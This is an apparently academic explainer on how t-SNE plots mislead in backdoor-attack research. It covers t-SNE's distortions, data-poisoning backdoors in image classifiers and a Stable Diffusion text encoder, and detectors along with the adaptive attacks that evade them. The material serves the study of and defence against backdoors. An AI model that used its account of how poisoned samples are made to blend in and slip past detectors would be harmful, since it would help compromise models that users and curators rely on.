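The kernel $t_{ij}$ falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian, which compensates for the lack of room on a plane. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance apart, compared with only three on a plane. An accurate map of the short distances would leave too little area for points at moderate distances, which van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem.

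In the example, leaving aside the averaging step, the truck should be about 20 times as similar to the photograph as the dog is. If the truck lies at distance 1 from the photograph on the plane, a Gaussian kernel of the original width would put the dog at distance 2, as in the feature space. The Student-t kernel falls off more slowly, so it puts the dog at about 6.3. Some of the white space between groups in a t-SNE plot therefore comes from the kernel rather than the features.

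The algorithm looks for positions that make the $q_{ij}$ match the $p_{ij}$. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$C = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This cost penalises separating close neighbours more than putting unrelated images together. Suppose that a pair of close neighbours should have 10% of the total probability, but the map puts them so far apart that they have 0.1%, while the other pairs share the rest in the right proportions. The cost, with natural logarithms, is 0.37. If two unrelated images should instead have 0.1% but lie so close together on the map that they have 10%, the cost is 0.10.

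The penalty for separating neighbours grows without limit as they move further apart. The penalty for placing the two unrelated images together stays below 0.11 however different they are, because it arises only from the probability they take from other pairs. t-SNE therefore does more to keep true neighbours together than to keep unrelated images apart. It still pushes dissimilar points apart, and van der Maaten and Hinton stress that it does so more strongly than its predecessor, SNE, when those points lie close together on the map.

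No formula gives the best positions directly, so the algorithm moves the points in many small steps. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, use an update that amounts to

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i + h\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\alpha p_{ij} - q_{ij}}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2}\,(y_j-y_i)$$

where $h$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 1$, two points attract each other if they are less similar on the map than in the features, and repel each other if they are more similar.

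The factor $\alpha$ is for early exaggeration, and van der Maaten and Hinton set it to 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. A pair with $p_{ij} = 0.001$ and $q_{ij} = 0.003$ would normally repel, but with $\alpha = 4$ it attracts, because 0.004 exceeds 0.003. Neighbours quickly gather into tight groups with empty space between them, and whole groups can then move past one another into a better arrangement.

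The original method starts by placing the points at random, very close to the centre of the plane. The function that t-SNE minimises has many local minima, so different starts can lead to different pictures. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality of the pictures varied little from run to run. De Bodt and colleagues say that modern implementations benefit from starting with a more informative layout.

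### What a reader can take from the picture

A t-SNE plot mostly gives information about local neighbourhoods. De Bodt and colleagues applied six methods to four datasets of text, cells and human genomes, and counted how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the original space were still among its ten nearest on the plane. t-SNE kept the most neighbours. PCA and another distance-based method did best on a second measure, the correlation between distances in the original space and distances on the plane.

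This result partly supports the way backdoor papers use these plots. Whether triggered images lie among trucks depends on their neighbours, and t-SNE preserves neighbours better than the other five methods. But it can still lose many of them, and the loss differs between datasets. De Bodt and colleagues recommend that papers which rely heavily on a plot report a measure such as the share of neighbours it preserves. They also advise against using a two-dimensional plot to support definitive statements about the data, and suggest testing any pattern separately.

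A cluster's size in the plot generally doesn't show how spread out its features are. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran the method on two groups of points, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the groups came out about the same size. This happens because t-SNE uses a separate bandwidth for each point, which expands dense regions and shrinks sparse ones. Density in the plot is unreliable for the same reason, so a small, tight cluster of triggered images doesn't establish that their features are unusually alike.

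Distances between clusters are also hard to interpret. Wattenberg and colleagues made three groups of 50 points, with one pair of groups five times as far apart as another. The plot showed this arrangement at perplexity 50, but at lower values the groups looked equally spaced. With 200 points in each group, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result. A triggered cluster that sits next to the trucks in a plot may therefore be no closer to them in feature space than to the dogs. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers to check how widespread this kind of misuse is, and described it as increasingly common.

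The axes have no meaning either, because rotating the picture doesn't change the objective t-SNE minimizes. De Bodt and colleagues suggest removing the tick marks, which encourage readers to measure distances.

### Choices that change a backdoor plot

A researcher makes several choices when drawing a feature plot, and these can make a backdoor look more or less hidden even when the model and attack stay the same.

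One choice is which classes to include. This determines whether readers can see if the triggered dogs stayed among the dogs, and it also affects the PCA step. With ten classes, the leading directions mostly describe differences between classes. With only trucks and triggered images, those directions are more likely to include the difference between the two groups.

A t-SNE plot is more likely to understate a real separation when it has few triggered images relative to the perplexity. Suppose that ten triggered images form a tight group far from 1,000 clean ones, and the perplexity is 30. Each triggered image has only nine others in its group, which can give a perplexity of at most 9. To reach 30, the algorithm has to widen the bandwidth until at least 16% of each triggered image's neighbour probability falls on clean images, however far away they are. Those links pull the group towards the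 clean points. A group of 100 triggered images could reach a perplexity of 30 without any such links.

Triggered images can come from the training data or the test data. The network learned to classify the poisoned training images as trucks, which shaped their features, but it has never seen the triggered test images. The training images matter to a dataset curator and the test images to a user of the finished model. A plot of one kind is weak evidence about the other.

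Perplexity also affects the picture. Van der Maaten and Hinton describe the results as fairly robust to it, but Wattenberg and colleagues show that very low values can be misleading. In their example, 500 random points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions formed what looked like distinct clusters at a perplexity of 2. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, recommend raising the perplexity until a score for spurious fragments stops falling quickly. They warn against going much further, because high values may merge clusters. Merging is the more serious error when the claim is that a backdoor is hidden, and plots at several perplexities would help readers judge whether it has happened.

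The random seed sets the points' starting positions, which affect the final picture. Van der Maaten considers it fine to run t-SNE ten times and keep the result with the lowest KL divergence, the quantity t-SNE minimises. That rule ignores the colours, so it doesn't favour either conclusion about the backdoor. A researcher who keeps the run in which the triggered points look best hidden has selected evidence for the conclusion that the backdoor is hidden. Wattenberg and colleagues found that stopping a run too early can also distort the picture, squeezing clusters into lines or even single points, and that no fixed number of steps is enough for every dataset.

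Even when all positions are fixed, the drawing order affects the picture because plotting software draws points one after another, and later points cover earlier ones. If 100 triggered points are drawn first and 1,000 clean points after them, the clean points may hide much of the triggered group. De Bodt and colleagues advise drawing the larger groups first or shuffling the order, and using small or partly transparent markers. They also recommend using the same scale on both axes, since stretching the picture in one direction changes the apparent gaps.

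### One layout for all the points

The sum in the denominator of $q_{ij}$ runs over every pair of points, so the position of each image depends on all the others. Adding 100 triggered images to a plot of 1,000 clean ones can therefore move the clean ones.

Liu and colleagues measured how far a t-SNE layout moves when one point is added. For a network's features of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the total displacement was about 4% of the layout's size, and it was similar for 5,000 images. Across their simulated and real datasets, the figures they show range from about 3% to 7%. These movements are small, but they started each second run from the finished layout of the first, which excludes the changes a new random start can cause. A backdoor plot also adds a group of similar points instead of one. Bergam and colleagues constructed a dataset in which adding one point destroys the visible clusters.

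For the same reason, readers cannot compare positions across two separate plots. In FTA's pair of plots, they can compare how mixed the colours are, but not how far the triggered points have moved.

Standard t-SNE also cannot place a new image, such as a single suspicious photograph, in an existing plot. It computes positions only for the images it received and does not learn a function that turns features into coordinates. Van der Maaten suggests running t-SNE again on the full dataset or training a separate model to predict positions on the map. Gisbrecht, Schulz and Hammer proposed kernel t-SNE, which learns an explicit mapping, and the software library openTSNE can add points to an existing layout.

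The earlier guarantee for fixed statistics covers a PCA projection fitted beforehand on other images, but not a gap between coloured groups in a t-SNE plot, because t-SNE coordinates depend on the random start and on every other image in the plot.

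## When does a t-SNE plot show false clusters or hide real ones?

A t-SNE plot can show a backdoor's triggered images as a separate cluster when their features barely differ from those of clean images, or mix the two groups when their features differ a lot. Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE separates clusters under certain conditions, but also that both errors can occur.

### Conditions that guarantee visible clusters

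Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, analysed early exaggeration, the opening phase in which t-SNE strengthens the attraction between neighbours. Their main condition is that each pair of points in the same cluster has at least a tenth of the neighbour probability it would have if that probability were spread evenly over the cluster. If the step size and exaggeration factor are also suitable, the cluster shrinks exponentially on the plane until it is small. The theorem doesn't rule out two clusters shrinking towards the same place, although Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely from a random start.

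Arora and colleagues proved that the clusters also stay apart, under stricter conditions. Within a cluster, most points must be about equally far from one another, with no pair much closer than that. Squared distances between points in different clusters must exceed the typical squared distance within a cluster by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of points, $n$. There are also limits on the number of clusters, $k$, their size, and the exaggeration factor, $\alpha$. Under these conditions, with at least 99% probability, every point ends up at least twice as far from points in other clusters as from points in its own.

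Two cases show how these conditions apply to backdoors. One is the truck class from the earlier Gaussian example, with 5,000 genuine trucks and 150 poisoned samples. The other is a plot like FTA's, with 1,000 clean images in ten classes and 100 triggered images that might form an eleventh group.

| Condition | Truck class, 2 groups | Plot like FTA's, 11 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Every group has at least a tenth of the average group size | Fails: 150 points, minimum 258 | Holds: 100 points, minimum 10 |
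| $k$ is far below $n^{1/5}$ | Doubtful: 2 against 5.5 | Fails: 11 against 4.1 |
| $\alpha$ is far above $k^2\sqrt{n}\log n$ and far below $n$ | Doubtful: between 2,450 and 5,150 | Impossible: above 28,100 and below 1,100 |

The usual exaggeration factors, 4 and 12, are far too small in both cases. The theorem also sets each point's bandwidth from the distance to its nearest neighbour, whereas ordinary t-SNE sets it from the perplexity.

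These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so t-SNE often works without them. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked both sets of conditions on real datasets with clear clusters, and no dataset met either set in full. In a sample of 10,000 handwritten digits, the kind of data Linderman and Steinerberger had used to show t-SNE working well, 46% of the pairs within clusters violated their main condition at perplexity 30. The theorems therefore explain why t-SNE can succeed, but they don't guarantee that a particular backdoor plot is accurate.

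The guarantees also describe how certain kinds of data will appear in a plot, but a reader has to infer the structure of the data from the plot. If the settings met the required conditions, a plot in which the triggered images blended with the others would show only that the triggered images did not form a well-separated, round cluster of sufficient size.

### How a small difference becomes a clear gap

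Reasoning from a visible gap back to the features is unreliable because of how t-SNE computes neighbour probabilities. In the earlier three-image example, the truck and the dog lay at squared distances of 1 and 4 from the triggered photograph, and the truck's neighbour probability was about 0.95. At the same bandwidth, adding 100 to both squared distances gives

$$\frac{e^{-101}}{e^{-101}+e^{-104}} = \frac{e^{-100}\,e^{-1}}{e^{-100}\left(e^{-1}+e^{-4}\right)} = \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-4}} \approx 0.95$$

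The shared factor $e^{-100}$ cancels. The dog was twice as far away as the truck, but it is now only 1.5% further away (10.20 against 10.05).

This calculation keeps the bandwidth fixed, while t-SNE sets it to match the requested perplexity, but the bandwidth comes out the same here. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities, so the old bandwidth still gives the requested perplexity, and Bergam and colleagues prove that no other bandwidth does. More generally, they show that adding the same positive constant to every squared distance in a dataset leaves the set of possible t-SNE layouts unchanged, at any perplexity. Multiplying every distance by the same number also leaves it unchanged, because the bandwidths change in proportion. By combining the two operations, they can turn any dataset into one whose points are almost equally far apart but which has exactly the same t-SNE layouts. A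 plot with two clear clusters can therefore come from nearly uniform distances.

One way to add the constant is to give each point its own extra coordinate, which is zero for all the other points. If that coordinate is $\sqrt{50}$ for each point, every squared distance rises by 50 + 50 = 100. In general this needs up to $n-1$ dimensions, and ResNet18 features have only 512, so the exact construction may not be possible for 1,100 images. Random noise in many dimensions has a similar effect, because it adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the distances became more nearly equal, but the plots looked much the same.

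Researchers often use PCA to reduce the number of feature dimensions before running t-SNE, which breaks the exact cancellation. But in Bergam and colleagues' experiments, datasets with very different degrees of separation still produced similar plots after PCA.

This doesn't contradict Linderman and Steinerberger, who argue that the data has at least as many clusters as there are separate clusters in the plot. They define a cluster by its neighbour probabilities, which the added constant leaves unchanged, while Bergam and colleagues measure clusters by distance. If a gap separates the triggered images from the rest of the plot, they may really be one another's nearest neighbours, because adding a constant preserves the order of each point's neighbours. A detector based on that order would work equally well with or without the constant. But the plot can't show whether the difference in distance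 is large or tiny. Discarding the constant may even help, since this can filter out noise.

The layout is also unstable when the distances between points are nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the distances by about 1%. Different changes led to very different t-SNE plots.

Some gaps in a t-SNE plot don't correspond to any difference in the data. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, ran t-SNE on a uniform square grid of 400 points from nine random starts. In two runs, the grid split into two well-separated pieces, so a random start can be enough to create a gap. They used a perplexity of 4, slightly below the usual range, so this rate may not apply to typical backdoor plots.

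### How a real difference disappears

The Gaussian example shows how t-SNE can hide a difference even when it preserves neighbours perfectly. The two groups lie 4 standard deviations apart in 512 dimensions. The squared distance averages 1,024 between two trucks, with a standard deviation of 64, and 1,040 between a truck and a triggered image. The difference of 16 is small compared with the variation, and trucks far outnumber triggered images, so only about two of a triggered image's 30 nearest neighbours would also be triggered, compared with about one if the groups did not differ. A map that preserved these neighbours would therefore put the triggered images among the trucks, even though the best detector has an AUC of 0.998.

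Distances add up the variation in all 512 directions, while the detector uses only one. Arora and colleagues' guarantee for Gaussian clusters therefore requires the gap between the means to grow with the dimension $d$, in proportion to $d^{1/4}$ up to logarithmic factors. The best detector's accuracy depends only on the gap in standard deviations, not on $d$.

Bergam and colleagues' example, in which a single added point hides the clusters, also depends on high dimension. They sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions and placed the extra point at the mean of the data. In so many dimensions, the squared distance from a typical point to the mean is only about half its squared distance to another point. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and t-SNE assigns it much of the neighbour probability that had linked points within each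 cluster. Adding the point hardly changed a PCA plot of the same data.

Their theorem covers the extreme case of perplexity 1. They constructed one dataset with two clear groups and another with none, and proved that adding a suitable point to each makes the two t-SNE layouts identical. Their experiments found similar damage at ordinary perplexities. An image whose features lie so close to the mean is unlikely to enter a researcher's plot by accident, so this mainly concerns a curator who uses t-SNE to screen data from untrusted contributors.

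t-SNE can also absorb outliers into the rest of the data. Bergam and colleagues measured the gap between one point and all the others as a multiple of the diameter of the others. With many points, this ratio can't exceed about 3.3 in a finished t-SNE layout (if the others span at least one unit), however extreme the outlier was in the original data. In practice, they rarely saw ratios above 0.2. They also plotted 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. The fraudulent ones were outliers in the original data, and a PCA plot kept most of them apart, but t-SNE mixed them with the rest. The proportion of fraud, 1%, is similar to the proportion of poisoned samples among the trucks, 2.9%, so a curator looking for a small group of unusual images could miss them in the same way.

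In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) studied the best possible t-SNE layout. If all the data points are equally far apart, every pair has the same neighbour probability. The layout matches this only if all pairs are also equally far apart on the plane, which for more than three points means putting them all in the same place. They prove a similar result for many random points on a high-dimensional sphere when the bandwidth is fixed. Almost all the points in the best layout lie in a ball whose radius shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows.

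This seems to conflict with Arora and colleagues' guarantee, since both results should apply to a sphere with a thin band removed around its equator. But a layout can be tiny and still have two separate clusters when enlarged, and Li and Mossel's numerical examples mostly support this explanation, though the structure inside each cluster is lost. Li and Mossel also point out that the positive results describe the layout at the end of early exaggeration. In their experiments, the layout changed considerably after that phase, so the guarantees may not cover the finished plots in papers.

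t-SNE can also hide clusters in real data. Yang, Chen and Corander ran it on five large datasets whose neighbour probabilities had a clear cluster structure, and none of the plots showed the main clusters. One dataset, from the space shuttle, had 58,000 samples in three large classes and four small ones. For the three smallest datasets, they tried perplexities from 10 to 150 without success. Another optimisation algorithm found layouts with lower values of the quantity t-SNE minimises, but these didn't show the main clusters either. A different visualisation method did show them, although its layouts had higher values of that quantity.

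Keeping the run with the best value, as van der Maaten suggests, therefore doesn't ensure that the plot shows the clusters. Haridas and Murray found the same problem with points along a straight line. A random start gave a slightly better value than a PCA start, but the PCA start preserved the line better. The datasets in the 2021 paper are much larger than the thousand or so images in a typical backdoor plot, so it isn't clear how often this failure affects such plots.

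### A backdoor plot with its own warning

*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) includes a t-SNE plot of a backdoor and warns readers against taking the gaps in it literally. The attack targets the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. The encoder turns each description, or prompt, into a vector called an embedding, which guides the image generator. The trigger can be a single unusual character, such as a Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one. When the trigger appears in a prompt, the encoder returns nearly the same embedding as it would for a prompt the attacker chose in advance.

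The plot shows how a clean encoder and an encoder with 32 backdoors embed the same 1,000 clean prompts. The two sets of points coincide, which suggests that the backdoors hardly changed the encoder's ordinary behaviour. Another 100 prompts contain triggers for ten of the backdoors. These form separate clusters, each of which also contains the embedding of the attacker's chosen prompt.

Triggered prompts that form a separate cluster in a t-SNE plot may not be far from clean prompts in the original embedding space. Struppek and colleagues caution that "the visualization with t-SNE might be misleading" in this respect. The backdoor sends many different prompts to almost the same position, and t-SNE draws the resulting dense spot as a separate cluster. The spot could still lie among the embeddings of clean prompts, since the attacker's chosen prompt is itself ordinary text. The plot is good evidence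 that triggered prompts reach their targets, but weak evidence about their distance from clean prompts.

If a patch attack makes the truck classifier give every patched image nearly the same features, those images may appear as an island in the plot even if their features are close to those of the trucks. When a paper compares such an island with its own attack, whose triggered images blend in with clean ones, part of the difference may come from how much the triggered features vary rather than how far they are from clean features.

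### Where to compute the silhouette score

Some papers add a number to the plot, often the silhouette score. For a point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other points in its own group, and let $b(i)$ be its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The score is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

If a triggered image is on average 2 units from the other triggered images and 8 units from the trucks, its score is 0.75. The score is 0 if the two averages are equal and negative if the trucks are closer. A dataset's score is the average over its points. With 5,000 trucks and 150 triggered images, that average mostly describes the trucks, so researchers should also report the average for the triggered images alone.

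A researcher can compute the score from the coordinates on the t-SNE plane or from the original features. On the plane it only measures the picture, including any distortion. Suppose that two equally large groups have squared distances of 100 within a group and 101 between groups. Because the shared 100 cancels, t-SNE treats them like two groups of identical points, with squared distances of 0 and 1. The ideal layout puts each group at a single point, and the score on the plane is 1, the highest possible. In the original features it is

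$$1 - \sqrt{100/101} \approx 0.005$$

Bergam and colleagues prove that the score in the features can be arbitrarily close to zero while the score on the plane is 1.

The silhouette score of a t-SNE plot can also change when the underlying features do not. Bergam and colleagues plotted 2,225 news articles on five topics and computed the silhouette score by topic. After they added 220 points chosen to disrupt the layout, the original articles' score in the plot fell by about half, although their input embeddings had not changed.

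A silhouette score computed from the original features avoids these problems because it uses the actual distances and doesn't depend on a random start, a perplexity or other points in the plot. But it still doesn't measure how hard the triggered images are to detect because, like t-SNE, it relies on distances that combine all 512 directions. In the Gaussian example, the average distances are about 32.00 within a group and 32.25 between groups, so the score is only 0.008, even though the detector's AUC is 0.998.

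### Checks on a feature plot

Researchers can check for unstable gaps by repeating the plot with several random seeds and perplexities. They should choose these settings in advance and show all the results. A gap that appears in only some runs, like the one in the uniform grid, may come from the optimisation. Arora and colleagues suggest a perplexity close to the expected cluster size, so for a group of 100 triggered images, at least one plot should use a perplexity near 100. Repetition doesn't reveal every error, because the shared constant cancels for every seed and perplexity, so all the plots can exaggerate the same gap. Clusters can also stay hidden across a wide range of settings, as they did in the shuttle data.

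A control plot with random labels shows what complete mixing would look like. Suppose a plot contains 100 triggered images and 100 clean trucks. The researcher keeps every point in place, shuffles the labels "triggered" and "clean", and recolours the points. t-SNE doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't need to be rerun. With shuffled labels, about five of the ten nearest neighbours of a "triggered" point will also be "triggered". If the real labels give nine, chance is unlikely to explain how closely the triggered images are grouped.

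Repeating the shuffle turns this comparison into a statistical test. If the two groups have the same distribution of features, the probability that the real figure is higher than those from all 999 shuffles is at most 1 in 1,000. This holds even though t-SNE distorts distances, provided that the researcher sampled the images independently and didn't choose the layout after seeing the colours. The test can show that the features differ, but not how much they differ. If the real figure is similar to the shuffled ones, the features may still differ in a way that the layout hides.

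Neither of these checks shows whether the backdoor caused the gap or overlap in the plot. To test this, researchers can give the same triggered images to a clean model, which has the same design and training but no poisoned samples. If dogs with the patch form a separate cluster there too, the gap comes at least partly from the patch's appearance. If they lie among the dogs in the clean model but among the trucks in the backdoored one, the poisoned training probably moved them. If they already lie among the trucks in the clean model, the overlap comes mostly from the trigger pattern and is little evidence of how well the hidden rule blends in.

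Struppek and colleagues report that prompts with the trigger had an average cosine similarity to the attacker's chosen prompt of 0.22 in the clean encoder and 0.89 in encoders with one backdoor, so the trigger character alone doesn't explain the high similarity. They could compare embeddings directly because they made each backdoored encoder by slightly modifying the clean one and trained it to give nearly the same embeddings for clean prompts. Two truck classifiers trained separately from scratch don't share coordinates in this way, so researchers should compute the silhouette score or the share of triggered neighbours within each model and compare the results.

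## Does overlap in the plot mean that triggered inputs cannot be detected?

Triggered inputs that overlap with clean inputs in a t-SNE plot may still be detectable. A detector can use directions in the feature space that the plot loses, other layers of the network, or a second network trained differently on the same data. Overlap still matters because several well-known detectors look for a separate group of samples in the features, and an attack that removes this group can defeat them.

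### Why triggered images often form a separate group

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, drew t-SNE plots of the target class for six existing attacks on CIFAR-10. The poisoned and clean samples were visibly separate in all six. The paper offers two explanations, which can both be true.

Poisoned samples may separate from genuine trucks partly because the trigger's signal is so strong. The final layer of the truck classifier computes a score for each class from the features, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Suppose "dog" leads "truck" by 8 points on a photograph of a dog. The patch then has to add more than 8 points in favour of "truck". It also has to work on photographs of horses and ships, where the correct class sometimes has a larger lead, so training tends to make the patch's contribution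 large enough for nearly all of them. The features of genuine trucks lack this contribution, so the poisoned samples end up to one side of them.

The network may also learn the patch as a shortcut, a rule that ignores everything else in the image. The label "truck" then covers two almost unrelated tasks, recognising trucks and recognising patches. Ordinary training rewards the network only for the right label, so the features of truck images and patched images must both lie on the "truck" side of the final layer's boundaries, but training does not otherwise push them together.

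### Turning the gap into a score

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a way for a curator to find the gap without knowing which samples carry the trigger. The curator trains a network on the suspect data, collects the feature vectors $R(x_i)$ of all samples with one label, and subtracts their mean $\bar{R}$. The next step is to find the direction $v$ along which the centred vectors vary most, known as the top singular vector. Each sample's score is its squared position along that direction:

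$$\tau_i = \bigl((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

The curator also needs an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples. The method removes 1.5 times that many samples from every class, starting with the highest scores, and then trains a new network on the rest.

This works when the poisoned group is far enough away to dominate the variation within the class. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, adding poisoned planes to the "bird" class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, and adding poisoned cars to the "cat" class raised it from 1,017 to 1,884.

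The feature vectors of 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned samples overlapped substantially in length and in position along a random direction, but they separated clearly along the top singular vector. The method failed on the raw pixels because ordinary differences between photographs obscured the trigger, so the network had to amplify the trigger's signal first.

The paper also proves when the score must work. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the means of the clean and poisoned features, and suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If

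$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some threshold flags fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples and misses fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones. For 150 poisoned samples among 5,150, $\varepsilon$ is 2.9%, so the gap has to be at least 14.4 standard deviations. If 10% of the class were poisoned, 7.7 would be enough. The guarantee therefore demands a wider gap as poisoned samples become rarer.

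The gap in the earlier Gaussian example was only 4 standard deviations. The score can work without the guarantee, but it has the same weakness as PCA. If genuine trucks vary more in some other direction, perhaps because of their colour or the camera angle, the top singular vector will mostly point in that direction and miss the gap.

Three other detectors use the same kind of features with different rules. Activation Clustering divides each class into clusters and, in the version Qi and colleagues tested, removes any cluster with less than 35% of the class. SCAn splits features into two components, scores each class, and cleans only the classes that score above a threshold. SPECTRE uses robust statistics, which a few outliers cannot distort much, and removes samples only from the class that looks most suspicious.

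### Four detectors, different verdicts

Qi and colleagues compared these four detectors on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, a small network with 64 penultimate-layer features. Each attack put 150 poisoned samples into the target class. The table gives the share of those samples that each detector removed, averaged over three runs, and the silhouette score computed from the features.

| Attack | ASR without defence | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Silhouette |
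|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 0.47 |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.29 |
| Blend | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.26 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.11 |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.09 |

Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image. A researcher who tested it only against Activation Clustering and SCAn would have concluded that feature-based detectors cannot find it, but SPECTRE, which uses a different statistic, removed nearly all of its samples. The silhouette score would not have shown whether SCAn could detect the attack, because Blend and TaCT have similar scores, yet SCAn removed none of Blend's samples and all of TaCT's.

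Activation Clustering removed no clean samples in the Blend experiment, so it evidently found no cluster below the 35% limit. It may have split the class along some ordinary difference between the images. When the researchers doubled the number of poisoned samples to 300, Activation Clustering removed 85.3% of them, along with 16.1% of the clean samples. SCAn, which had removed none of Blend's samples, now removed 94.7%.

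Qi and colleagues' own attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, suppress the separation by keeping the correct labels on some of the training images that carry the trigger. The network can't fit those images if the trigger alone determines its output, so it has to combine the trigger with other features. The triggers in the poisoned samples are also weaker and more varied than those the attacker uses later. In the t-SNE plots, the poisoned samples mixed with the clean ones.

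The attacks also survived the defences. After SPECTRE cleaned the data and the researchers trained a new network, the ASR was still 69.0% for Adap-Blend and 94.8% for Adap-Patch, compared with 5.7% for Blend. When a control experiment used Adap-Patch's triggers without the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poisoned samples, so the triggers alone don't explain the result.

The low removal rates don't prove that the two groups had the same features. Spectral Signatures removed 225 samples from every class, and removing the same number at random would have caught about 4% of the poisoned ones. Spectral Signatures caught 13.3% and 10.0%, which is poor for a defence but two to three times the chance rate.

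SPECTRE removed 225 samples from a single class. If it had chosen the target class and then removed samples at random, it would have caught six or seven of Adap-Patch's 150 poisoned samples in each run. It caught none on average, which suggests that it usually chose the wrong class. If so, the result is weak evidence of how well the poisoned samples blended into the target class.

The ranking of the detectors also changed with the dataset. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned samples of Blend or TaCT. Spectral Signatures removed 70.9% of the poisoned samples for Blend and 97.5% for TaCT, but also discarded 17.8% of the clean images.

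### A boundary fitted with the true labels

Qi and colleagues also tested how well someone who knew which samples were poisoned could separate them from the clean ones. They used a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary that best separates two labelled groups, and plotted each sample's distance from that boundary. The adaptive attacks brought the two groups much closer together than the ordinary attacks did, but Qi and colleagues acknowledge that "there is still a difference between poison and clean distributions".

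This is an oracle test because it uses labels that a real defender doesn't have, but it directly tests the claim that two groups are indistinguishable. If a boundary separates new samples better than chance, the groups' full features must differ at least that much, even if they overlap in the t-SNE plot.

The samples used to measure the separation must be different from those used to fit the boundary. Otherwise, the boundary can exploit accidents of the sample. Suppose that 150 "poisoned" and 5,000 "clean" samples come from exactly the same Gaussian distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of $d$ independent directions. Their sample means will still differ slightly in every direction, and the expected squared distance between them is

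$$d\left(\frac{1}{150}+\frac{1}{5000}\right).$$

With 64 features, this gives a gap of about 0.66 standard deviations along the line between the sample means and an apparent AUC of 0.68. With the 512 features of a ResNet18, the gap is about 1.9 standard deviations and the apparent AUC is 0.91. On new samples, the AUC along either line would be 0.5. The histograms in Qi and colleagues' paper appear to show the same points used to fit the boundary, so part of the remaining difference could be due to chance.

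A better test would fit the boundary on half the samples, measure the AUC on the other half, and repeat this with several random splits. With 75 poisoned and 2,500 clean samples in the test half, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.03. An AUC of 0.52 would therefore be within the error of 0.5, while 0.70 would be clear evidence of a difference. A flat boundary can also miss some differences, such as when the poisoned samples have the same mean as the clean ones but spread more widely, so researchers should also try a more flexible classifier.

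A high AUC in this test wouldn't give a curator a working defence, because the curator would still have to find the right direction without labels. The four detectors differed at this step.

### Other layers of the same network

Most feature plots show the penultimate layer. The features in that layer are a statistic of the image, just as the coordinates on a plane are a statistic of the features. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so by the same inequality as for any fixed statistic, the total variation distance between triggered and clean images can shrink from layer to layer but never grow. A detector might therefore still find the trigger earlier in the network, even if triggered and clean images overlap completely in all 512 penultimate-layer features.

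A simple detector needs the trigger to stand out from ordinary variation, and the network increases that contrast as it processes the image, so the earliest layer isn't necessarily the best place to look. Tran and colleagues found that their score worked on many of the later layers. They reported results for the second-to-last residual unit because the method removed the most poisoned images there on average.

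In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li measured how the difference between triggered and clean images changes with depth. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between an image's features and the average features of clean images from the target class. The gap grew until what they call the critical layer, then shrank as the trigger moved the triggered images towards the target class. The critical layer was not always the penultimate one.

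On GTSRB, Jebreel and colleagues' PCA plots of the usual layer showed triggered images from BadNets and Blend poorly separated from clean ones. Activation Clustering detected 0.3% of the triggered images for BadNets and 0% for Blend. Jebreel and colleagues instead added up the similarities at three layers and detected 99.99% and 100%. They selected the layers using only clean images, so the method needs no knowledge of the trigger. It also flagged 6–7% of clean inputs, which would be a nuisance for a user who rarely receives a triggered one.

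*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) includes t-SNE plots from several depths of a ResNet-18. Some show "all-to-all" attacks, in which images with the trigger receive the label of the next class in the list instead of one fixed target. For the all-to-all version of BadNets, the groups separated in some shallow and middle layers, but less so in deeper ones. For the all-to-all version of WaNet, the groups did not clearly separate in most layers.

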